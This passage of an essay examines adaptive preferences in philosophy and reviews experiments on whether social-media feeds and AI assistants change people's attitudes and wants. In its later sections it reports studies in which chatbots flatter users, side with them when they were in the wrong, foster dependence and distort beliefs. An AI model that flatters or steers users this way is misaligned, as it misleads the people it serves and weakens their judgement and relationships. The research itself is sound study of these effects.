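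The woman could face a similar test if she learned that her feed had dropped opera because cooking kept her watching longer. Many people already know roughly why their feeds look as they do and still enjoy them. Colburn's test gives no reason to distrust their preferences.

### What the person can do or be

In *Development as Freedom*, Sen (1999) imagines an employer who can hire only one of three poor labourers. Dinu is the poorest. Bishanno has only recently become poor and is the unhappiest. Rogini has a chronic illness that the wages would let her cure, but she has been deprived all her life and bears it cheerfully. An employer who cared only about happiness would hire Bishanno. Sen thinks this overlooks how much the job would do for Rogini, because long-standing deprivation can look "muffled and muted" when we measure it by how people feel. He would look instead at people's capabilities,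 meaning what they are able to do and be, which doesn't require anyone to reconstruct the history of a want.

Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* reports that in a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, 45.6% of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows tended to be worse off in health and nutrition. Sen (2002), in *Health*, warned that self-reported illness can be "extremely misleading". Richer Indians still tend to report more illness than poorer ones, according to *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, even though the poor are usually less healthy by measures such as life expectancy.

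Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports with diagnostic tests on the same people and found that the reports substantially understated hypertension and lung disease. This is good evidence that people can be worse off than they say, but adaptation need not be the cause. Someone who has never had their blood pressure measured may not know that it is high.

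Nussbaum thinks Elster's account condemns too many adapted preferences. Children give up wanting to fly like birds, and short adults give up hoping to become basketball stars. These people have adapted their preferences to what is possible, and they are probably better off for it. She argues that we need an account of what everyone is entitled to in order to distinguish them from people who have adapted to hunger or abuse. She lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation and play, and holds that lacking any of them is bad for a person whether or not that person minds.

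Nussbaum met women in Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable source of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they were much less content and demanded clean water and electricity from the local government. The programme could have looked like a failure in a satisfaction survey. Nussbaum still gives some weight to what people want, and considers it important that the women were happy with the improvements and would not have chosen to go back.

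Elster makes a related argument about the Industrial Revolution. Suppose people rate their lives at 8 in a village. After moving to an industrial town, where they learn to want more, they rate their lives at 6, but would rate a return to the village at 4. A utilitarian who added up satisfaction would favour the village. Elster rejects this because a small loss of satisfaction can't always outweigh a large gain in autonomy. He admits that some of the new frustration might come from unrealistic hopes, and that this leaves a gap in his argument. On his view, if the woman became less satisfied after her feed widened, that alone would not show that the change was a mistake.

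Nussbaum's standard is what the woman can do now, regardless of how her wants formed. If she can still follow local affairs, see her friends and get enough sleep, a feed full of cooking may deprive her of nothing important, even if she lost her taste for opera because it was out of reach. If she no longer hears that the council plans to close her clinic, she has lost something, even if she narrowed the feed herself. Elster and Colburn could reach the opposite verdict in both cases, because they ask how her preference arose. Elster also considers her present options when he tests whether she is free to do otherwise, but only as evidence of where her preference came from.

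### The disagreement with von Weizsäcker

Von Weizsäcker also starts from the fact that people come to favour what they have, but he finds it reassuring. Someone attached to what she has will accept only a change good enough to overcome that attachment, so a series of accepted changes is unlikely to lead back to where it began. Elster draws the opposite lesson, that a person's contentment may be a poor guide to whether she would be better off with something else.

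The mug experiments that von Weizsäcker cites can support arguments for or against relying on preferences. Nussbaum describes how the legal theorist Cass Sunstein uses such findings to argue against it. If people value things more because they have them, Sunstein argues, we can't use their preferences to justify the laws that helped decide who has what.

The two theorists also disagree about people who always want what they lack. Von Weizsäcker thinks such tastes make it impossible to rank outcomes, while Elster finds them less troubling than adaptive ones. In his example, a man has half a unit of one good and one and a half of another, and he welcomes any change that gives him more of the good he has less of. After three such changes, his total has fallen from 2 units to 0.625. Curing him of these tastes would improve both his autonomy and his welfare, whereas curing someone of adaptation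 may increase her autonomy but leave her less satisfied.

If the woman declined an offer to bring all the opera back, neither theorist would have to treat her refusal as final. Von Weizsäcker could ask whether she would accept a little opera at a time, which would still leave the decision to her. Elster would ask how she came to refuse. Her acceptance of the feed's changes is also weaker evidence here than von Weizsäcker's reasoning suggests, because a feed can change too gradually for her attachment to the old mix to give her a reason to object.

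### Reasonable bargains and the charge of paternalism

Critics of this view question philosophers' right to tell people that their wants are defective. Nussbaum replies that governments should secure capabilities and leave people free not to use them. Someone with enough food may still choose to fast. Similarly, a platform could make local news easy to find without making anyone watch it.

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, argues that Nussbaum often misreads people who are making the best of bad options. Jayamma, one of the women Nussbaum describes, worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. She did not protest, and Nussbaum concluded that she seemed to have no sense of being wronged. Baber calls this "highly speculative". In Baber's view, Jayamma has adjusted her feelings but kept her preferences. On this reading,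 she would most like a better job, but since she can't get one, she would rather do her present job without frustration.

Baber defines a preference as a disposition to choose something when adequately informed. By that definition the fox never stopped preferring grapes, because he would have taken them if he could have reached them. A theory based on preferences can therefore explain why both he and Jayamma are badly off, without relying on a list of capabilities. Baber accepts that true adaptation happens but thinks it is less common than many writers suggest.

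The philosopher Serene Khader agrees with Nussbaum that bad circumstances can deform people's wants, but denies that people with such wants have lost the ability to judge and choose for themselves. Another philosopher, Donald Bruckner, argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and that the test should be the person's own appraisal of them. Many lay people seem to partly share these views. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey about a woman who endures domestic violence, found that respondents often thought she had adapted and tended to see her attitudes as rational and free. Their opinions are evidence about how to regard her choices, but not about how well her life is going.

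Baber's reply works well for a user who stays with a poor feed because her friends use the same platform. She would take a better feed if she could get one, so the remedy is to offer it. But poverty mainly limits what people can get, while recommendation software may change what they would choose. If the woman would now turn down opera even when fully informed, she no longer prefers it in Baber's sense, and a theory based on preferences gives no grounds for objecting on her behalf.

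Asking the woman what she thinks of her own tastes has a similar weakness, since the feed may have influenced that opinion too. Colburn discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife brought up to be obedient, who doesn't want to wash the dishes and disapproves of herself for it. Her disapproval comes from her upbringing, so it is no more trustworthy than that upbringing. Still, a video feed is a much weaker influence than an upbringing, so the viewer's opinion of her own tastes deserves more trust than the wife's disapproval.

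The charge of paternalism is weaker against a platform than against an aid worker who challenges a villager's wants. The aid worker intervenes from outside, but a platform can't avoid influencing its users' wants because it already decides what they see. Changing the ranking replaces one influence with another. The charge is still serious if a company imposes its own idea of a good life and gives users no way to refuse. Nussbaum designed her list of capabilities to support constitutional guarantees against harms such as hunger and violence. Most narrow feeds cause no comparable harm, so the list gives less reason to override what their users want.

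### Opportunity, whatever people come to want

The economist Robert Sugden avoids judging preferences by basing welfare economics on people's opportunities, partly because experiments suggest that people often lack well-defined preferences. In the simplest version, a person has more opportunity whenever she gains options and loses none. The woman would benefit from access to foreign films even if she never watched one, and the benefit would not shrink if using her feed led her to dislike them.

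This standard stays fixed when tastes change, and nobody has to decide which of her wants are really her own. However, if she gains the films but loses the local news, the standard can't rank the two situations. Nussbaum could say that the news matters more, and Mitelut and colleagues would weigh each option by what it contributes to the woman's agency.

When poverty takes options away, the loss is usually visible, such as the lack of a better job or clean water. A platform can keep every opera video in its catalogue but rank them so low that the woman never sees one, and a simple count of her options would show no loss. But people tend to favour whatever is near the top of a list, as the users did in the simulation by Chaney and colleagues. To protect her from a narrowing feed, an account of opportunity has to count only what she can find with reasonable effort. She also has to know that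 the opera is there, a condition Elster includes in his own test of freedom.

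## Do feed algorithms change what people want? The experimental evidence

To find out whether the woman's feed changed her taste for opera or merely hid opera from her, researchers should assign feeds at random, since people who end up with different feeds probably differed to begin with. They need a measure other than engagement, because anyone who sees more cooking videos will probably click on more of them. They should also check again once everyone is back on the same feed, since an acquired taste should last at least a while.

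The largest experiments that measured something other than engagement were about politics. Political attitudes are an imperfect stand-in for preferences because they mix beliefs about the facts with judgments about what matters. But some survey questions, such as ranking policy issues by priority, come close to measuring a preference.

### Seven weeks on X

In 2023, users of X could choose between two feeds. In one, an algorithm picked and ordered the posts, including some from accounts the user didn't follow. The other showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited active US users, 76% of whom already used the algorithmic feed, and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. The final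 survey had 4,965 respondents. About 85% reported sticking to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

Some people therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they had. The table compares each group of switchers with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. Effects are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks those significant at the 5% level.

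| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that the Trump investigations are unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All attitudes to policy and current news | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
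| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Among those who switched the algorithm on, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively, and they gave higher priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

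Neither switch had a detectable effect on party identification, affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party) or life satisfaction. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties are too stable to change in a few weeks, while views on policy and current events are easier to influence.

Switching the algorithm off did not undo the shift. A lack of data can't explain this, because about three times as many people took part in this half of the experiment as in the half that switched it on. A full reversal would have lowered the combined measure of attitudes by about 0.12. A rough 95% confidence interval for the actual change, calculated from the published p-value, runs from −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a fall that large.

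Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help to explain the asymmetry. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed about 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts, 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. The researchers calculated that, on a chronological feed, these people would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had kept that feed throughout. After people turn the algorithm off, they still see posts from accounts they followed while it was on, so they don't get their old feed back.

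This makes the asymmetry hard to interpret. People who switched the algorithm off may have kept their opinions because they now held them firmly, or because they still saw posts from the same activists every day. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The evidence for lasting effects comes from comparing two sets of people, and the minority who had already chosen the chronological feed may be unusual, for example in wanting more control over what they see. The researchers found similar results after reweighting the groups to match on age, education and other recorded traits, but they acknowledge that unrecorded traits could still matter.

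### Why Meta's users did not change

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on both platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but the researchers detected no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes over three months.

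This is compatible with the result from X, because Meta's users were switching the algorithm off, which had no detectable effect on X either. Someone who had used Facebook for years before 2020 already had a list of friends and pages, perhaps built partly from Facebook's suggestions. If an algorithm influences people mainly through such lists, an experiment that leaves the lists in place will miss most of its influence. Gauthier and colleagues point out that experiments in which people leave Facebook, and so stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow, have found some political effects.

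Other explanations could also reconcile the two results. Meta's chronological feed showed users more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, but on Facebook it also showed them less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends. These changes could have pushed attitudes in opposite directions and cancelled out. X is also an unusually political platform, and in 2023 its algorithm favoured one side. An algorithm that amplified both sides equally might not change average opinion.

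### Moving hostile posts up and down

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that reorders a person's X feed as it loads. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitude, such as support for undemocratic practices or opposition to bipartisanship. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four.

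In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Americans completed the ten-day study. After three days without changes, the extension pushed hostile posts far down some people's feeds. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts that matched people's politics. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news site that the extension didn't remove any posts.

The day after the study ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 points warmer on a 100-point scale than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.5 points colder than their own control group did. Both estimates are uncertain, and the first could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 4.1 points. Nearly three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers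 wanted.

In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw more hostile posts also rated themselves about 5 points angrier on a 100-point scale, and those who saw fewer rated themselves about 5 points less angry. But in the final survey, there was no significant difference in the emotions people associated with social media over the previous week. The anger probably passed quickly, while the change in feelings about the other party lasted at least a day. This is some evidence that more than mood had changed, although a day is too short to show a lasting effect.

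The 2024 preprint reported no significant effect on engagement. But the version *Science* published in 2025 reported that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

### Five new rankings for six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same technique on a larger scale. Over about six months around the 2024 US election, they altered the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of people using a desktop computer. Of the 9,386 people in the study, 2,729 kept the platforms' own rankings and the others received one of five alternatives:

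- moving up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion and reasoning
- doing the same while also moving down insults and outrage
- replacing political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes about the two parties
- replacing political posts with ones that a language model expected both sides to find valuable
- adding news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political leanings

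Averaged over the five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which is a very small effect. This includes a fall of about 1.5 points in the gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one, which averaged about 40 points. Only two rankings had a statistically significant effect on their own: the one that added news and the one that moved down insults and outrage.

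The new rankings had no detectable effect on well-being. Stray and colleagues measured it with the WHO-5, a standard questionnaire about how often people have recently felt cheerful, calm, active and well rested, and how often their days have been full of things that interest them. The average effect was −0.003 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.04. People did report slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly when the ranking added news or challenged stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the organisers should have tested the rankings on users first, or that more news about the other side is "just kind of a downer".

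The effects on engagement were mixed. Daily time on the site fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. These changes look small partly because participants averaged only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites combined on their computers. The extension couldn't change what they saw on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because people would then also have a reason to adapt their posts to it.

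Earlier experiments with Meta had also changed which posts people saw, by removing reshared posts or demoting sources that people agreed with, and they too found no effect on polarisation. The organisers think those experiments tested the wrong changes, since showing someone more posts from the other side is different from showing her posts that both sides value.

Their results suggest that the effect of a new ranking can last as long as the ranking does. They also describe the effect as permanent, but they ran the last survey while the new rankings were still in place, so they didn't test whether people would keep their new attitudes without them.

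### A sleep reminder that kept people up

Research on tastes outside politics began with ratings. Cosley and colleagues (2003) asked MovieLens users to rate films again and showed some of them false predictions of their ratings. The new ratings moved towards the false numbers. Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) found a similar effect for television shows that people had just watched. This could be anchoring, in which people adjust the number they give without liking the film or show any more or less. Luo, Yao and Zhang note in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) that in the Music Lab experiment of 2006, the effects of minor social cues built up and made some songs succeed arbitrarily. This shows how easily popularity can shift, but not necessarily that tastes changed, since a listener may try a popular song out of curiosity.

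Newer studies of music recommendations often measure listeners' satisfaction. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of methods that match recommendations to the mix of things a person already likes, describes a study in which 40 Spotify users listened to recommended songs and added some to a playlist. Making the recommendations more or less biased towards popular songs had no significant effect on satisfaction. But a few listening sessions can't show whether someone's taste in music is changing, and according to the survey, companies' own tests often last only a few weeks. The Netflix experiments were also fairly short and recorded only what people did on Netflix.

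Luo and colleagues followed people for longer after a much smaller change. In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, the platform made these clips more likely to appear between 1 and 5 a.m. in the feeds of a randomly chosen 10% of users. It stopped boosting the clips for each user once that user had received one.

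The campaign backfired. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treated group with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treated group and total use was 2.18% higher. This was despite only 18% of the treated users receiving a reminder, compared with 2% of the controls. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and then there was no detectable difference.

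The researchers estimated that late-night use rose 93% among people who received a reminder because of the campaign. That percentage is probably too high, because they calculated it relative to an average that includes the third or so of the sample who were never on the app at that hour. But even a much smaller increase would be a surprisingly large response to one clip of under thirty seconds.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had little evidence that some users would like celebrity videos because it had rarely shown them any. They argue that the reminder clips provided that evidence and that the system kept using it after the campaign. Changes in users' feeds are consistent with this explanation. In the following eight weeks, the share of recommendations that went to games was about 4% higher for treated users than for controls. The share for anime was about 2.5% higher, and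 the share for books was 2.4% lower. In general, the categories that gained most had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos before the campaign. The researchers found no effect on live-stream viewing, which the campaign's change to the ranking did not cover.

If this is right, the viewers' tastes stayed the same and the system got better at serving them. But other explanations could account for part of the result. Treated users became more likely to watch what the system recommended in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better choices within each category, but a growing habit of watching late at night could contribute. People may also prefer different videos at 3 a.m., in which case longer nights would change the mix in their feeds without the system learning anything about celebrities. The researchers also predicted that the reminders would most affect the feeds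 of users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit this prediction, but the differences between users are not statistically significant.

Luo and colleagues followed participants for longer than the political experiments did, but they measured only engagement, not how people slept, how they felt or whether they were glad to have the extra videos.

### Changed people or changed surroundings

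In these experiments, an effect that outlasted the intervention did not necessarily mean that the person had changed, because something around them had often changed too.

| Experiment | Last measurement | What still differed around the users |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | After seven weeks, on the assigned feeds | The feeds and the accounts people followed |
| Guess and colleagues | Within the three-month study | The feeds |
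| Piccardi and colleagues | One day after the study ended | Perhaps what X's own system had learned that week |
| Stray and colleagues | With the new rankings still running | The feeds |
| Luo and colleagues | Eight weeks after the campaign | What the recommender had learned |

The study by Piccardi and colleagues comes closest to removing these differences, but it followed people for only a day. It also measured warmth towards a group, which may depend on beliefs about what its members are like. Someone who sees fewer posts calling for political violence may conclude that fewer people want it.

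Changed beliefs could also explain much of the result from X. A person who reads many posts attacking the Trump investigations may come to think that prosecutors are breaking the rules, while caring about the rule of law as much as before. The ranking of policy issues is the closest these experiments come to measuring preference, but a person may rank crime higher because she now thinks there is more of it.

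These experiments are therefore good evidence that feeds can change some attitudes, but weak evidence that they change basic tastes. The experiments could easily have missed such changes. They lasted weeks or months, while people use these platforms for years. Most of the control groups also used a recommender, so the experiments mainly compare one recommender's influence with another's. When both groups share one system, as on the Chinese platform, what it learns from the treated users can alter the control group's feeds, which makes the measured effect too small.

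If a feed influences someone mainly through the accounts she follows, she can undo much of that influence by unfollowing those accounts, though she may not want to undo it if the feed has changed her tastes.

### A study that could settle it

A better experiment would recruit people who are new to a platform, whom its recommender has not yet influenced, and randomly assign them to a personalised or an unpersonalised feed for perhaps a year. Researchers would then reset the accounts of half of each group, clearing their follow lists and records of past behaviour, and leave the other half's unchanged. For the next few months, everyone whose account was reset would see identical posts, because people with different tastes would otherwise soon build different feeds again.

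The researchers would measure preferences away from the platform. They could offer people a choice between a documentary and an hour of clips, with a full description of each, or play them unfamiliar songs without naming the artists. Separate factual questions would help detect changes in belief.

Suppose the people who had used the personalised feed now chose clips more often than the others did. If only those who had kept their accounts did so, their surroundings would be the likely cause. If the difference survived a fresh start but disappeared once everyone had the same information, it would reflect beliefs. If it faded within a few weeks, habit would be a good explanation. If it lasted for months despite the fresh start and the shared information, it would be strong evidence that the feed had changed what people want.

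Such a study would have to be large. As a rule of thumb, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, each group needs about 16/*d*² people. For an effect of 0.12, like the shift in attitudes on X, that is about 1,100 people per group. If half the effect faded after the fresh start, it would take about 4,400, and an effect of 0.03 would require nearly 18,000. (Asking people the same questions at the beginning would reduce these numbers.)

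Independent researchers would struggle to recruit so many people and keep them for a year. Stray and colleagues spent more than $400,000 on recruitment and contacted over 250,000 people to get 9,386 participants, of whom 3,739 answered the final survey. Outsiders also can't erase what a recommender has learned about someone, although they could ask people to open new accounts. A platform could do this much more easily, since it controls the feeds and already assigns users to test groups at random.

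## Do AI assistants steer what people choose?

If someone still wants different things a month after she stops using an AI assistant, it is easier to conclude that she has changed than it would be with a feed. An assistant leaves her with no list of followed accounts that will go on influencing her. But it may also be able to change her more than a feed can. An assistant often recommends one course of action and gives reasons for it, while a feed shows many items, most of which she can scroll past. An assistant may also remember what she told it last month, and some can act on her behalf.

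Assistants also ask people what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences in exchanges like these. It cites a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people favour a medical treatment more when told the odds of surviving than when told the odds of dying, even though the two descriptions are equivalent.

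Many people already ask AI assistants for help with personal decisions. According to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), users asked what they should do in their own lives in about 6% of 639,000 conversations with Claude, the company's assistant. They asked most often about health, careers, relationships and money.

### Do people act on the advice?

For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 UK adults talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Even when an AI grader had rated the advice as high-stakes, more than 60% said they had followed it.

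However, 59.5% of the hobby group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so the 16-percentage-point gap is more informative than the headline figure. The trial can't show how many people would have done the same thing without the advice. For example, a man who asks whether to see a doctor about his knee may already have been about to book an appointment. By the follow-up, the advice had made no detectable difference to well-being compared with chatting about hobbies.

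### Flattering advice

AI assistants can also steer people by telling them they were right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the cases where the forum had decided the poster was in the wrong.

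In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Those who got the flattering one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two other experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute and read a single reply. It made no significant difference whether they thought the reply came from a person or an AI.

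Cheng and colleagues measured judgements and intentions straight after one sitting, so their study doesn't show whether participants later apologised. A change in belief could also explain the result, because someone who becomes convinced that she did nothing wrong has less reason to apologise, however much she values the friendship. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which supports this explanation. In the imagined disputes, the non-flattering reply took the forum's side against the participant, so criticism may account for some of the difference.

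A longer trial dealt with that last problem by including a neutral chatbot. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. Each week, they said how inclined they were to take a personal problem to their chatbot, and how inclined to take it to friends and family.

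People who used the flattering chatbot still leaned towards friends and family, but by 0.37 points less than the neutral group on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. The flattering chatbot had no detectable effect on how happy or unhappy people felt overall.

The narrower gap appeared early and then persisted. That looks more like people finding out how pleasant their chatbot was than like a taste that grows with use. The weekly question was also about that particular chatbot, so the answers don't show that people had become keener on AI advice in general.

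Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three chatbot styles, without labels, and pick the one they would most want to keep talking to. The flattering chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Many people evidently like flattery before any long exposure to it, which helps explain why models trained on user feedback learn to flatter.

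### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

The best evidence that chatbots can change what people want comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions acted warmly and encouraged a relationship, while others were cold and formal.

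People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet at the end of the month, people who had used the warm versions rated their desire for future AI companionship 5.8 points higher than those who had used the cold ones, after adjusting for their initial ratings. In a parallel trial, where 1,506 people had just one conversation, the chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on this desire a month later.

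This is a stated desire for AI companionship in general, so it is closer to a change in preference than the weekly question about one chatbot. The evidence from behaviour is weaker. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. But on average, participants with warm versions were not significantly more likely to do so than those with cold ones, partly because a surprising number said goodbye to the coldest version.

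Kirk and colleagues also grouped people by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at parting from it had risen or fallen. About 23% had come to like it less but miss it more. Some people would land in that group by chance, so comparing the warm and cold versions is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more person ended up in the group. A month with a warm chatbot produced no detectable gain in emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

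Giving chatbots information about their users has had limited effects. Kirk and colleagues gave some chatbots access to earlier conversations, which mostly made no difference. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. They felt closer to it over time, whether or not it had information about them. Those whose chatbot had no personal information, or had access only to earlier sessions, also became less comfortable asking other people for advice. But the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the daily surveys or something else might have caused that change. Luettgau and colleagues found that access to personal details raised reported advice-following from 73.6% to 77.7%.

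Results on loneliness depend on when researchers measure it. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each day's chat than before it. Their loneliness also fell gradually over the week, but so did the control group's. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with chatbots to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier research in which people who chatted for longer were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. People who are already lonely may chat more, so these associations can't show that chatbots caused these outcomes.

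### Distorted judgement in real conversations

In experiments, researchers choose the topics and how the chatbot behaves, so studies of ordinary use are also helpful. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace users' value judgements with the model's, or lead users to act against their own values. In one pattern, users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged.

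Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk. The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, and found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and acted against their values in 0.018% (roughly 270). Some users who had sent messages drafted by the AI regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me".

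The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, the category closest to preference drift. This is weak reassurance, because they could see only one conversation at a time and counted a case as confirmed only if the user gave some sign of it in that conversation. Someone whose values had shifted over several months might see nothing to complain about.

Ratings have the same limitation. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found above-average approval for those with at least a moderate risk of distortion and for those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Approval was below average when users had acted against their values, probably because many of them already regretted it.

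### When the assistant does the shopping

An assistant that buys things can steer a choice without persuading anyone. Amazon's Buy for Me, for example, completes purchases from other shops when a customer asks it to. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) uses a theoretical model to compare an assistant that recommends two products with an agent that picks one for the buyer to approve. Both have exact information about what the buyer values, but the buyer gives too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out more in a comparison.

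Suppose that without an AI assistant, a woman would pay $600 for a television worth $1,000 to her, a gain of $400. With the assistant, the price falls to $560, but the assistant also shows her a set that costs $400 and is worth $780 to her. The first television is the better deal, with a gain of $440 compared with $380. But it costs 40% more and is worth only 28% more, so the difference in price stands out. If she gives that $160 difference one and a half times its proper weight, it feels like $240, which is more than the $220 difference in value. She buys the cheaper set and gains $380, $20 less than she would have without the assistant, even though the assistant ranked the two televisions correctly.

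The numbers are invented, but Guo and colleagues prove that this can happen. An agent would have removed the buyer's bias and bought the better television. Delegation can still hurt buyers in the model, because an agent that gives quality its full weight sometimes lets sellers raise prices.

Real AI agents have imperfect information about what people value, and they may be biased. Retailers are already rewriting their websites to get more recommendations from AI systems. Delegation could also make preferences harder to observe. If a shopper approves whatever the agent puts in her basket, her purchase history shows the agent's predictions of what she wanted, much as a feed's logs partly reflect its own ranking.

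### Will people with the same adviser choose alike?

If millions of people consult one model, their choices could converge even if none of them feels pushed. How much they converge depends on how many choices the advice determines. Suppose people spread themselves evenly over ten restaurants, so that two random people pick the same one 10% of the time. An assistant then recommends one restaurant to everyone. If the advice determines where 16% of people go (the gap between the two groups in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues) and the rest choose as before, the chance that two people pick the same one rises only to about 12%. If it determines where 75% of people go, the chance rises to about 61%.

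An assistant that tailors its advice would produce less convergence than this, and could even increase variety. Guo and colleagues cite research showing that search query suggestions can widen the range of products people consider and buy. The trials of flattery and companionship do not show whether people converge, because they compare average answers between groups, and an average can stay the same while individual answers move closer together.

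Shared mistakes are a more definite worry. The MIT Sloan School of Management reports that when people had lost their jobs, language models told them to cut spending too sharply, even if they had savings. A human adviser can make this mistake too, but a popular model may repeat it to everyone who asks a similar question.

### The case for being steered

Much of this influence may be good for people. The economist Tim de Silva and colleagues found that language models generally give good long-term financial advice, although the quality depends heavily on how people phrase the question. "AI seems to be nudging people in the right direction," de Silva told Stanford's business school. Many people have no better adviser, and some tell Claude they use it because they can't afford or reach a professional.

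A woman who starts saving for retirement because an assistant explained compound interest has changed her plans, but perhaps not her basic preferences. Even if her preferences did change, Elster would give more weight to the better-informed ones. Good advice can also widen her options by telling her about a training course or a benefit she had never heard of. The simulations in which good advice gradually narrows a person's choices leave out this kind of discovery, because the simulated person has the same four actions throughout.

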